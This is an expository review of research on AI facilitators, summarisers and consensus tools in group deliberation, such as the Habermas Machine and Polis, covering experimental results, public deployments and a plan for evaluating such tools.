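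A program checked the chat every ten seconds, and when somebody had written something new, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It sent a message only if the best score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw the same messages, and in others each member received private ones. Both versions had the same success rate, but people liked the shared facilitator better. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that it told each member something different.

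GPT-5 may have succeeded where GPT-4o had failed partly because it is a better model, but the task was also easier in several ways. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group started with the right answer. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they only had to count. The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which member had information about each topic, such as teaching or funding. A facilitator at the hospital would rarely know in advance to ask the booking clerk about referrals.

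The definition of success matters even more. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group that split two to one in that candidate's favour counted as a failure. Córdova and colleagues report how much more likely the groups with GPT-5 were to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose, and readers can work back from the odds ratios to the number of groups.

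| | No facilitator | Private GPT-5 | Shared GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Unanimous for any candidate | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups gave the right answer about two thirds of the time, with or without GPT-5. Almost all the improvement came from more groups reaching unanimity. If the researchers had counted majority votes, as Alsobay and colleagues did, the benefit might have been much smaller.

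The benefit still matters. The additional unanimous groups were wrong no more often than the others, which suggests that GPT-5 didn't merely hurry groups into agreeing on anyone. Many real committees also need everyone's support. But the trial is better evidence that an AI can help a divided group agree than that it can correct a group whose members all start out wrong.

The facilitators had a modest effect on how much information groups shared. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, yet they chose just as well. As in the cities experiment, the number of facts people shared was a poor predictor of how well they decided.

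### Dividing money between charities

Many groups have to agree on priorities when there is no correct answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such decisions, with 879 participants in groups of three. Each group held three discussions about different sets of three charities. In each discussion, members privately divided a budget among the charities, chatted for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The researchers gave away $7,200 according to the results, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the money.

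The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all given the same short instructions. The second used only Gemini and compared two kinds of facilitator with having none. One kind summarised people's views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The other watched for six common problems, such as one person staying silent or everyone agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one. Every group in the second experiment tried all three conditions in random order.

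Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without an AI, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the other facilitator. But at least half the discussions without an AI ended with a score of 100, so agreement had little room to rise. Members all had the same information about the charities and little reason to argue. The result is weak evidence about whether an AI could help people who disagree strongly.

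Participants tended to say they preferred a round with an AI. Those who liked the summariser most often praised the structure it gave the discussion, while those who preferred the other facilitator mentioned its questions. Many of both also said the AI had made sure everyone was included. People who preferred to talk without an AI usually said their group already agreed, and some found the AI disruptive.

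This preference is weaker evidence than it sounds because two of the three rounds had an AI, so people choosing at random would have picked an AI round two-thirds of the time. Participants' ratings immediately after each round show no advantage for the AI. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and the score for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI and 4.4 with either AI facilitator. Parisi and colleagues also write that people trusted the process more with an AI, but none of the survey questions they list was about trust.

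Participation did not become more equal. Members of a group differed about as much in how many messages they wrote with an AI as without one, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages overall (14 per discussion instead of 15). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because people praised the AI for including everyone even though it had not balanced the conversation.

"Illusion" is a little too strong, because a quiet person may feel included when a summary mentions her point, even if she writes no more than before. Counting messages would miss that. On average, though, participants didn't report feeling more heard after the rounds with an AI. Most likely, some valued being acknowledged and mentioned it when asked for a reason, while others noticed no difference.

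The results also seem to conflict with those of Alsobay and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o drew out the quietest members. Group size may be one reason, since it is harder to stay quiet in a group of three than in a group of five. The two teams also measured different things, and someone who contributes a crucial fact in a single message can still rank low in a count of messages.

In the first experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude. Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 500 words per discussion, compared with about 226 for Claude and 100 to 122 for the three human participants together. Participants wrote slightly more with Claude as facilitator. A company that chose its facilitator by user preference could therefore end up with one that writes most of the discussion.

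### How a summary might move money

The facilitators may have influenced what people agreed on, though they did not affect how much people agreed. In the second experiment, the Global Fund for Women's share of the budget fell by 5.5 percentage points after discussions with the AI facilitator that watched for problems, and by 3.8 points after discussions with the AI summariser. If all groups had counted equally, this would have cost the charity roughly $65 of the $6,281 given away in that experiment, but the same shift in a city's budget would be serious.

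Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own. Parisi and colleagues suspect the shift came from repetition. The AI's summaries often restated the exact split each person had proposed. An unusual proposal that the others might have ignored could then become an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

Suppose two people want to give a charity 40 per cent and a third wants to give it 10. Their average is 30 per cent. The AI reports that proposals range from 10 to 40, and the group settles on the midpoint, 25 per cent. The summary is accurate and recommends nothing, but it has given one person's view as much weight as the other two people's combined. The effect should be larger where opinions vary more, and Parisi and colleagues saw larger shifts for charities on which unaided groups differed widely.

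One of their transcripts shows how this might happen. A participant proposed giving 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to housing for orphans. Another had allocated nothing to the orphans, but said this could change. Gemini repeated both splits, and the first participant then offered to accept the second. Gemini asked whether everyone was comfortable giving the orphans nothing, but also invited them to argue for a small share. Within about half a minute, all three had accepted. However, they all liked animals and might have reached the same result without Gemini.

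GPT-5 mini's influence was less subtle. In one discussion it offered three ready-made splits before anybody had proposed one, including an "urgent need" option that gave half the money to humanitarian aid in Sudan. One participant simply chose that option. It is easier to forbid an AI from introducing its own numbers than to forbid it from summarising accurately.

The evidence for steering has several weaknesses. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 possible comparisons. At least one of these would probably look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. But the shifts for the Global Fund for Women were significant at the 0.1 per cent level, which would survive a correction for 18 comparisons.

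More seriously, as in the Yale experiment, members of a group are not independent, and here they usually ended up with nearly identical splits. Parisi and colleagues do not say whether their test compared people or groups. If it compared people, correcting for the dependence within groups could raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06, which would no longer be significant.

The two falls are not independent either, because Parisi and colleagues measured both against the same unaided discussions. If those groups were unusually generous to the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would seem to have reduced its share. The researchers had everyone's splits from beforehand, so they could have checked this by comparing how much people changed them during each discussion.

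Repetition also doesn't explain why this charity lost money. If the AI had repeated unusually high proposals as often as unusually low ones, the effects should roughly have cancelled out. Perhaps people who disliked the charity proposed very low shares while its supporters were more moderate, but Parisi and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could test the effect of repetition directly by giving some groups summaries with the numbers and others summaries with only the reasons.

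The setting may have made people unusually easy to anchor. They had five minutes, no personal stake in any of the charities and a reason to agree, so it made sense to accept whatever split was on the screen. With more time or stronger opinions, they might have resisted. But many real committees face similar pressure when they reach the last item on the agenda with five minutes left and members who want to leave.

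The experiment also had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a person would have steered these groups more or less. The Yale moderators moved votes by about 20 points, but they had instructions to take sides. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a fairer comparison, a Finnish trial by Grönlund and colleagues that randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford University's online platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings.

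This is encouraging, but Gelauff and colleagues built the platform, and it is a very different kind of facilitator. It manages the speaker queue and the agenda, and it privately encourages quiet people to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has neglected. It doesn't chat with the group as a character or ask anyone to reach a consensus. Organisers worried about anchoring could start with a tool like this, because it gives the AI fewer chances to repeat anyone's numbers.

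### Questions before the discussion

A chatbot can also talk to people one at a time before the group meets, so it can ask each person many questions without taking up the group's time. Most of this work uses a Socratic approach, in which the chatbot asks people to explain their views and avoids giving its own.

In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez (2025) tested such a chatbot on 5,000 people in two experiments. He used deliberation.io, an open-source platform for discussing public policy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in July 2025 that Washington, D.C. would be the first American city to use the platform.

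The Socratic chatbot asked participants to set out the arguments for their own position. In the first experiment, on gun rules related to mental health, people with extreme views became significantly more moderate than those who wrote down their reflections alone, used an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or used one that only corrected their grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the Socratic chatbot only with the grammar checker. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and they also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

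Arguing for their own side made people less sure of it. Enríquez concluded from the conversations that people had thought more about other points of view, not that their arguments had improved. Only some of the effects remained a month later.

Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as with the other tools. That is reassuring, but people can feel in control while being swayed. The effect was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views, tended to follow cues from political leaders and rarely talked to supporters of the other party. These people may have the most to gain from reflection, but they may also be the easiest to influence. A moderate opinion is also not necessarily a better one. For example, if a villager in Mae Salaep had moderated his objection to the water rule, he would still have had the same amount of water.

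These experiments also ended without a group decision. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) went further and studied group discussion. Their 1,173 participants first spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. They then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three.

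Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video on an index of how well people gave reasons, respected other views and looked for common ground. They also scored higher than discussions after solitary writing, which had no detectable benefit over the video. The chatbot improved discussion only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

The AI model that did the scoring, Google's Gemma 4, had also acted as the chatbot, so it might have favoured phrases that participants had picked up from talking to it. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. These checks make a large bias less likely but don't rule out a small one.

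By the end, opinions in every condition had shifted in the same direction, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Among people who used the chatbot, more of that shift happened before the meeting. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people, which is reasonable for the average participant on these three policies. They did not measure whether the groups reached better conclusions, and the groups had no decision to make.

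This is a fairly attractive use for anyone setting up an AI tool. The chatbot is used only before the group meets, so it can't summarise the discussion, choose the next speaker or announce a consensus. Its questions can still influence people, but they then have a whole meeting to hear from other people.

### What better models might change

Some of the facilitators' faults in these experiments look like those of early products. A current model could write shorter messages, interrupt less and recognise that a newly mentioned fact undermines the group's favourite option. Better timing doesn't require a better model, since Córdova and colleagues achieved it partly by letting GPT-5 stay silent. Newer models might also handle longer meetings with more people, which none of these chat experiments tested.

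A better model could also add up the evidence. In the cities experiment, a program that counted the facts people mentioned would have picked Eldoron for 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, but only 23 per cent of those groups picked it. Alsobay and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to recommend a city because they wanted the decision to remain the group's. If the AI names the winner and everyone goes along with it, the group may choose better, but the AI will have made the decision.

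A sensible middle course is for the AI to show each fact, who mentioned it and which option it supports, and to let members change how much each fact counts. A group that still preferred Myloria would then know why. GPT-4o already had instructions to keep track of pros and cons, so a running list may not be enough unless somebody also asks the group to go through it before voting.

Anchoring is harder to remove, because every summary repeats some things and leaves out others. Even a more accurate summary would make a lone proposal more prominent. The AI could report how many people support each proposal, ask each person for a figure privately before showing them anyone else's, or leave numbers out until people have discussed their reasons. None of these choices about how to run the meeting is neutral, however capable the model, so the paradox of facilitation applies to an AI as much as to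 a person.

Scale makes the problem worse. A human facilitator who tends to repeat low offers affects only their own groups, and another facilitator may have the opposite habit. But if thousands of groups use the same model with the same instructions, any similar tendency in the model could push them all in the same direction. Even a shift too small for any one group to notice could change how a whole city spends its money.

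None of these experiments separates the effect of the model from the effect of how researchers used it. Córdova and colleagues changed the model, but also the task, the timing, the group size and the definition of success. Alsobay and colleagues have made their platform open source, so another team could repeat the cities task with a current model and change nothing else. If most groups still chose Myloria, a better model would not be enough, and designers would have to change what the facilitator does.

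## Writing the group's conclusion and leaving the decision to people

When a discussion ends, somebody has to write down what the group thinks. At the hospital, the minutes could read "We will hire more staff once we have checked the referral records" or "We want to shorten the waiting list". Everyone might accept either sentence, but the board would know what to do only from the first. A person who writes the conclusion, or a language model that drafts it, therefore has a good deal of power.

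The best-known system for this job is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

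### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The members of a group never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. One language model writes 16 candidate statements based on all the opinions. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick the winning statement.

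*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the machine produces four winners in this way. It eliminates the other 60 of 64 drafts based on guesses about how members would vote, and nobody in the group sees those 60. The members then rank the four winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.

The rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs so that near-copies can't split the vote. Suppose two managers at the hospital want to hire staff now, while the clerk, a nurse and a doctor want to check the referral records first. The model writes one statement about hiring and three nearly identical ones about checking. If only first choices counted, the three versions might get one vote each and hiring would win with two. When compared in pairs, each version of checking beats hiring three to two, so one of them wins.

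Next, each member privately criticises the winning statement. The machine writes new drafts from the opinions, the critiques and that statement, and the members rank the new drafts. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, whereas some other tools ask for them. A wrong guess works like a miscounted vote. If the model mistakenly predicts that the clerk wants to hire now, hiring wins that batch by three to two. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warn that such mistakes may be more common for people who don't write standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

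### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group its mediator. The mediator and the machine each wrote a statement from the others' opinions, and the others preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and the promise of a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats a professional. The machine wrote longer statements, about 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with its statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

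Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it longer, so in a further experiment they also ranked statements from a version of the machine that was not given their critiques. They preferred the statements that took the critiques into account.

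Criticism also gave the minority more weight. The researchers converted each text into a score between "for" and "against". Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. But this method can't detect a missing reason, so a statement could give opponents of hiring their full weight and still leave out the clerk's point about referrals.

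Members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on each side of a question, and the gap grew by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority widens it by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one switch in every five groups. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. The drafted statements therefore had an effect that reading opinions alone did not, but nobody in either condition had a conversation, so the experiment can't show that the machine works better than a meeting. Members also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having any mediator who consults people privately.

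In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused such shifts and found no significant link, but their estimate leaned towards one, so a small effect remains possible. The study also had no comparison assembly that met without the machine.

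### Whether approval hides disagreement

The machine selects statements that people will rank highly, which gives vague wording an advantage. Everyone at the hospital can approve of "We want patients treated promptly and staff time used well" because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design treats agreement as necessary, because it cannot end by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. Participants write only twice and rate only twice, and they never have to defend a reason to anyone who disputes it. He adds that the designers misread Habermas, who thinks that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

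Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an argument they haven't settled. The designers could prompt the machine to describe disagreement, but the voting rule would still pick the draft that members seemed likely to rank highest. A draft such as "We disagree about whether to hire" would lose to a more pleasant one unless enough members valued candour. The designers would therefore have to change how the machine selects statements as well as what it writes.

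Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that aiming for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages that anyone can inspect. This would make the process easier to check, but it could also erase a minority's view. If 100 of the residents share an unpopular view and one of them sits at each table, that view could be left out of every table's statement and never reach the next stage.

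*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the experiments show people rank the machine's statements highly, but don't show that they deliberated well. It recommends testing whether people have brought their perspectives together or merely found the wording acceptable. This is a fair criticism of the 56 per cent figure. It applies less to the measured shifts in opinion, though these don't show whether anyone's reasons improved.

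Ordinary AI summaries seem more likely than the Habermas Machine to neglect minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 4,500 judgements of deliberation summaries and found that language models tended to under-represent minority stances. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of comments can also affect a summary. Someone who pastes residents' comments into a chatbot and asks for the common ground gets neither the vote nor the round of criticism, and in the British experiments it was the criticism that gave the minority more weight.

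One advantage of private writing is that the poorer farmers in Mae Salaep could have got their complaint about the water rule into the first draft without anyone being named. The complaint would have survived the vote only if enough of the 12 players had dared to rank it highly.

### Mapping opinions instead of merging them

On Polis, an online platform for large groups, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another. The software then places people who vote alike close together and divides them into opinion groups, without needing a single statement for the whole group.

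Polis finds common ground by multiplying the rates of agreement in each group. The table gives an invented example in which 100 residents vote on two ideas for the hospital. The example leaves out a small correction that Polis makes for statements with few votes.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff now | 90% agree | 10% agree | 74% agree | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
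| Publish waiting times for each operation | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

A simple count puts hiring first, while Polis puts publishing first because both groups support it. The larger group can't win on size alone. A platitude could still score highest, and a view held by too few people to form a group may not show up on the map.

Votes show who agrees with whom but not why. A language model can sort thousands of statements by topic, describe what distinguishes each opinion group, and draft a readable report. But the report can also hide divisions that the map showed. "Most residents want to hire more staff" is accurate, since 74 per cent agreed, but it leaves out that nearly everyone in one group is opposed. With Polis, at least, a reader can check the claim against the votes. A good summary would give each group's figures next to every claim about what residents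 want.

The group could also publish several statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions proportionally. This approach suits a report to a council better than a plan everyone has to carry out, because somebody still has to choose between the statements.

### Letting members contest the draft

If an AI writes a single conclusion, members need a way to object to how it represents them. Zaghouani (2026) proposes a procedure for this in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. The system links each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it, and a member can flag a clause and explain in up to 100 words what is wrong. The AI then offers two or three other wordings. If a fifth of the active participants object to a statement, the group must reconsider it. A random sample of members reviews the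 final text before everybody votes.

In his example, 12 of 200 people discussing city transport want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design". One of them objects that they had asked for vehicles that can carry wheelchairs, and chooses a wording that includes this request.

The system tests whether a contribution influenced a clause by writing the clause again without that contribution. If the clause hardly changes, any resemblance between the two was probably a coincidence. This test is more reliable than looking for similar wording alone, because two people can make the same point independently.

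Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and it has drawbacks. Tracing clauses to individuals could make people less frank, as Zaghouani acknowledges. A farmer in Mae Salaep who owed his neighbour money would not want a record of his complaint about the neighbour's pipes. The procedure also gives facilitators more control over the conclusion than ordinary members have. Facilitators can veto any text if they document a reason, while members need the support of a fifth of the group just to have it reconsidered.

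People may also accept the use of an AI editor but doubt its edits. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026) tested an assistant that rewrote participants' ideas to make them more specific and measurable. Most participants approved of the changes. A third remained sceptical, but still endorsed the organisers' use of the revisions. An organiser who asked only whether people minded the tool would have missed those doubts.

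A simpler safeguard is to let any member attach a short dissent that neither the AI nor the facilitator can edit. It would take a few minutes, and the board would see that the clerk disagreed and why.

### When an aid becomes a decider

Members who are free to reject an AI's draft may still never do so, partly because it is the only draft. Changing a sentence takes less effort than writing a rival page, so the group argues about wording and leaves the structure alone. The Habermas Machine offers four drafts, but they all come from the same model. In its last step, people choose between two of its statements. They can say they disagree with both, but one can still win. This was harmless in the experiment because the result bound nobody. A hospital could have one member write a competing draft before anyone sees the AI's, and include "neither" as an option on the ballot.

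Time pressure can have the same effect. If the draft appears five minutes before the meeting ends, the group can finish only by approving it. To avoid treating a lack of time as consent, the organisers can decide in advance that an unfinished discussion will continue next week, or that the board will receive a list of open questions.

A rule about justification is the least visible way for the decision to pass to the AI. Suppose the hospital's managers may depart from the AI's recommendation if they explain why in writing. Departing from it then takes an afternoon more work than following it. A manager who departs from it and is wrong will also get the blame, while one who follows it can blame the software. After a year, the AI is in effect setting the staffing level. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove much of the imbalance.

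### The case for letting an AI decide

Some people would welcome this result, and they have good arguments, including speed. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a larger and much slower case, the reform of the United States' system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates produced a widely praised formula through many rounds of consultation, but the process took 20 years, and patients lived with the old rules in the meantime.

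People also have little attention to spare. *Habermolt* argues that AI mediators have made it easier to combine opinions but not easier to take part, because participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Someone with two jobs might prefer an imperfect representative to having no representative at all.

A program can also treat similar cases alike, and it owns no land that could benefit from its decisions. An AI dividing the water in Mae Salaep would have had no deal with a tea investor to protect.

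Consistency is valuable only if the rule is right, since a consistent program repeats its mistakes everywhere. Having no personal stake doesn't make a program impartial, because a company trained it and somebody wrote its instructions. Palomo Hernández notes that Google has an interest in people seeing AI as good for democracy.

The evidence on AI representatives is discouraging so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI personas with a real deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue and then answers questions about it. The personas did not reliably reproduce the opinion patterns of the population they represented. *The Deliberative Deficit* found that groups of language models, when made to engage with different perspectives, converged on which considerations mattered but not on what to do. A representative built from detailed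 knowledge of one person might do better than a persona built from demographic facts, and models are improving quickly.

However, better models would not resolve the objections about legitimacy and accountability. People who lose a vote can often accept the result because they had a say and can try again. If an AI allocates the water and a family's crop fails, the family needs someone who can explain the decision, change it and lose office over it. They have no such person if the council says the system made the decision.

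When an AI makes a decision, the people who live with it also lose what they would have learned by making it themselves. In Catalyst, people felt they learned most from drawing the diagrams themselves. Villagers who receive a finished plan for their water won't know which assumption to revisit when the rains change. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints from short exchanges with an AI, but they had written opinions and criticised a draft, which people who delegate the whole decision would not do.

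The kidney formula suggests a reasonable division of labour. People argued about the principles in public, and the formula now applies them to each case because holding a meeting about every organ would be impossible. An AI could assign operating slots under rules the hospital's staff had agreed, as long as patients could appeal to a person and the staff reviewed the rules regularly. Delegation is much harder to defend when the dispute is about the rule itself, as it was in Mae Salaep.

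### Stating the purpose beforehand

Arguments about who decides are easier to settle before the discussion than after it. Aubert and Perez recommend that organisers state in advance whether they want expression, training, information, a formal public decision or collective action. They found that the aims of participation often stayed vague, and it could be unclear whether organisers wanted to make a decision with people or get them to accept one already made. In seven of the 18 ADD-ComMod cases, participants said unclear aims or surprises had weakened the group's cohesion.

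The table applies their five purposes to the hospital. The last two columns are suggestions.

| Purpose | What the AI can usefully write | What the organisers should promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | A map of opinions, including rare ones | To publish it without forcing a consensus |
| Training | Questions and explanations about the waiting list | That nobody will treat an answer as a vote |
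| Information | A report on what staff know and dispute | That a named person will read it and reply |
| Formal decision | Competing drafts of a staffing policy | A voting rule, and a person who answers for the result |
| Action | A list of tasks, with gaps marked | Money and staff to carry it out |

Aubert and Perez explain that for the first three purposes, what people say doesn't necessarily commit them to anything, which can make it easier to speak openly. AI makes this freedom easier to abuse. An organiser can collect comments as "expression" and months later use a language model to extract the residents' consent to a plan. Organisers who want to reuse contributions for a new purpose should first ask the people who made them.

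Their recommendation comes from experience with the 18 projects, and they did not test whether projects with a clear purpose did better. Stating a purpose takes almost no effort and gives participants something to hold the organisers to, though the stated purpose can be false.

### What public bodies did with the results

Public bodies have begun to use AI in deliberation, but it is easier to find out that they consulted people than what they changed afterwards. Washington, D.C. has used the platform behind Enríquez's chatbot in city proceedings, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), but this does not show that residents' answers changed a policy.

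Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, helped analyse a national online discussion about the acceptable limits of AI in public services. According to Sitra's *Summary*, the organisers wanted to turn citizens' opinions into a rulebook for public authorities. That purpose is clear, and it is easy to check whether authorities adopt rules that reflect what people said.

The University of Turku, also in Finland, was updating its guidelines on AI in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes a project there called Student Compass. In April, 470 students met on Zoom in 86 small groups. Each group met for about two hours with a trained human facilitator and wrote three recommendations, 258 in all.

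Student Compass was also an experiment. As Jäske, Kulha and colleagues explain in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, it varied two uses of AI separately: helping students learn about the topic and helping them combine their viewpoints. Unlike most studies of complete systems, this design can show whether AI is more useful for informing a group or for writing its conclusion. The researchers planned to compare what students learned, how their attitudes and trust changed, and how they rated the discussion and its results.

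The final report leaves those comparisons for a later publication and gives satisfaction scores only for all the students together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the scores averaged 9.0 for having enough chances to speak and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting. They don't show the effect of AI, because they combine groups that used it in different ways.

The researchers gave the recommendations to the university's vice rector, Tapio Salakoski, on 27 May. In the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*, he praises the recommendations and says they are very much in line with what the university was already doing. Another member of the university's AI working group had learned that students didn't know enough about the AI tools on offer, and said the university should tell them more.

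Salakoski may be right that the students largely agreed with the university, but a short summary is easy to agree with. The researchers condensed the 258 recommendations into six messages, such as "AI must be used responsibly". The university's list of these six leaves out two of the more demanding proposals in the full report: that students should generally be free not to use generative AI, and that the university should never rely on detection software alone to accuse someone of misconduct. The vice rector received the original recommendations, so nobody concealed anything. Still, people who read only the list would not know that the students had asked for limits on what the university may do.

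Kulha and colleagues write that whoever convenes such a discussion must respond to the recommendations and explain what will happen, or why nothing will. Jäske also advises the university, if it uses the method again, to agree in advance who will receive the results. For Student Compass, an adequate response would be the new guidelines and a reason for each major proposal the university turned down, including the two missing from its list.

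## Testing a deliberation aid before relying on it

Suppose a regional health service wants to use an AI facilitator in meetings like the one about the hospital's waiting list. It could test the tool by randomly assigning groups to meet with or without it and measuring several results separately. This would be better than holding a few trial meetings and asking staff whether they liked the tool, because good ratings wouldn't show whether staff made better decisions or whether the tool had pushed them towards one option. Researchers have used most parts of the plan below, but nobody has run the whole plan.

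Each group works on two tasks. One is a hidden profile task, such as choosing the best of three invented sites for a clinic. The other has no right answer, such as dividing a fixed sum between extra operations, new equipment and home visits. The results aren't binding, so a faulty tool can't harm patients.

### The comparison groups

McNall argues in *Towards an evaluation framework for participatory modeling* that evaluators should compare a method with the available alternatives instead of judging it in absolute terms. Three comparisons are useful for an AI facilitator.

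| Comparison group | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| No aid | Whether staff would have done as well by themselves |
| A human facilitator | Whether the AI does better or worse than the person it might replace |
| The same tool with another model or prompt | Whether the result depends on a choice that participants never see |

All the groups need the same information and amount of time. If some people first spend seven minutes with a chatbot, the others should spend seven minutes on something else. Li and colleagues used an irrelevant video for this. They also used written questions, which helped to show what the chatbot itself added.

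The condition with a human facilitator needs several facilitators, or it tests only one person. Parisi and colleagues left this condition out, partly because facilitators differ and partly because hardly anyone hires a professional for a five-minute meeting. Leaving it out is reasonable for short chats, but a hospital might well hire a facilitator for a two-hour meeting about its waiting list.

Recruitment can also bias the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people are less willing to take part in a deliberation when they learn that it uses AI, and that the effect depends on their attitudes to AI. If the health service asked for volunteers for its AI meetings, it would be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. It should invite everybody in the same way, explain that any group may get the AI, and assign the groups only after people have agreed to take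 part. It should also record how many refuse, because those people will have to use the tool if the service adopts it.

### Five things to measure

| Result | How to measure it | What failure looks like | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowledge questions, and a test of stating an opponent's view | People know no more, or opponents reject the account of their view | People's ratings of their own understanding |
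| The decision | Private votes on a task with a known answer | More groups agree, but no more of them are right | The level of agreement, or the number of facts mentioned |
| Participation | Who made each point, and whether others used it | Junior staff speak more, but nobody takes up their points | Message counts, or ratings of feeling heard |
| Satisfaction | Confidential ratings, with separate figures for junior staff and for those who lost the vote | A high average hides an unhappy minority | Asking only volunteers, or only which version people prefer |
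| Control of assumptions | Planted assumptions for groups to find and change | A false assumption decides the result and nobody changes it | The fact that the tool provides a list of assumptions |

Knowledge questions should ask people to apply what they learned, for example by predicting what will happen to referrals if the wait falls by two weeks. Self-ratings can fall even when people have made progress, because people often realise how little they know about something when they try to explain it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who had reflected alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched the irrelevant video.

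Testing whether people understand their opponents is harder. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in the United Kingdom to write three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give, on Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An argument written by an opponent passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with arguments from their own side. Between 54 and 71 per cent passed, depending on the topic.

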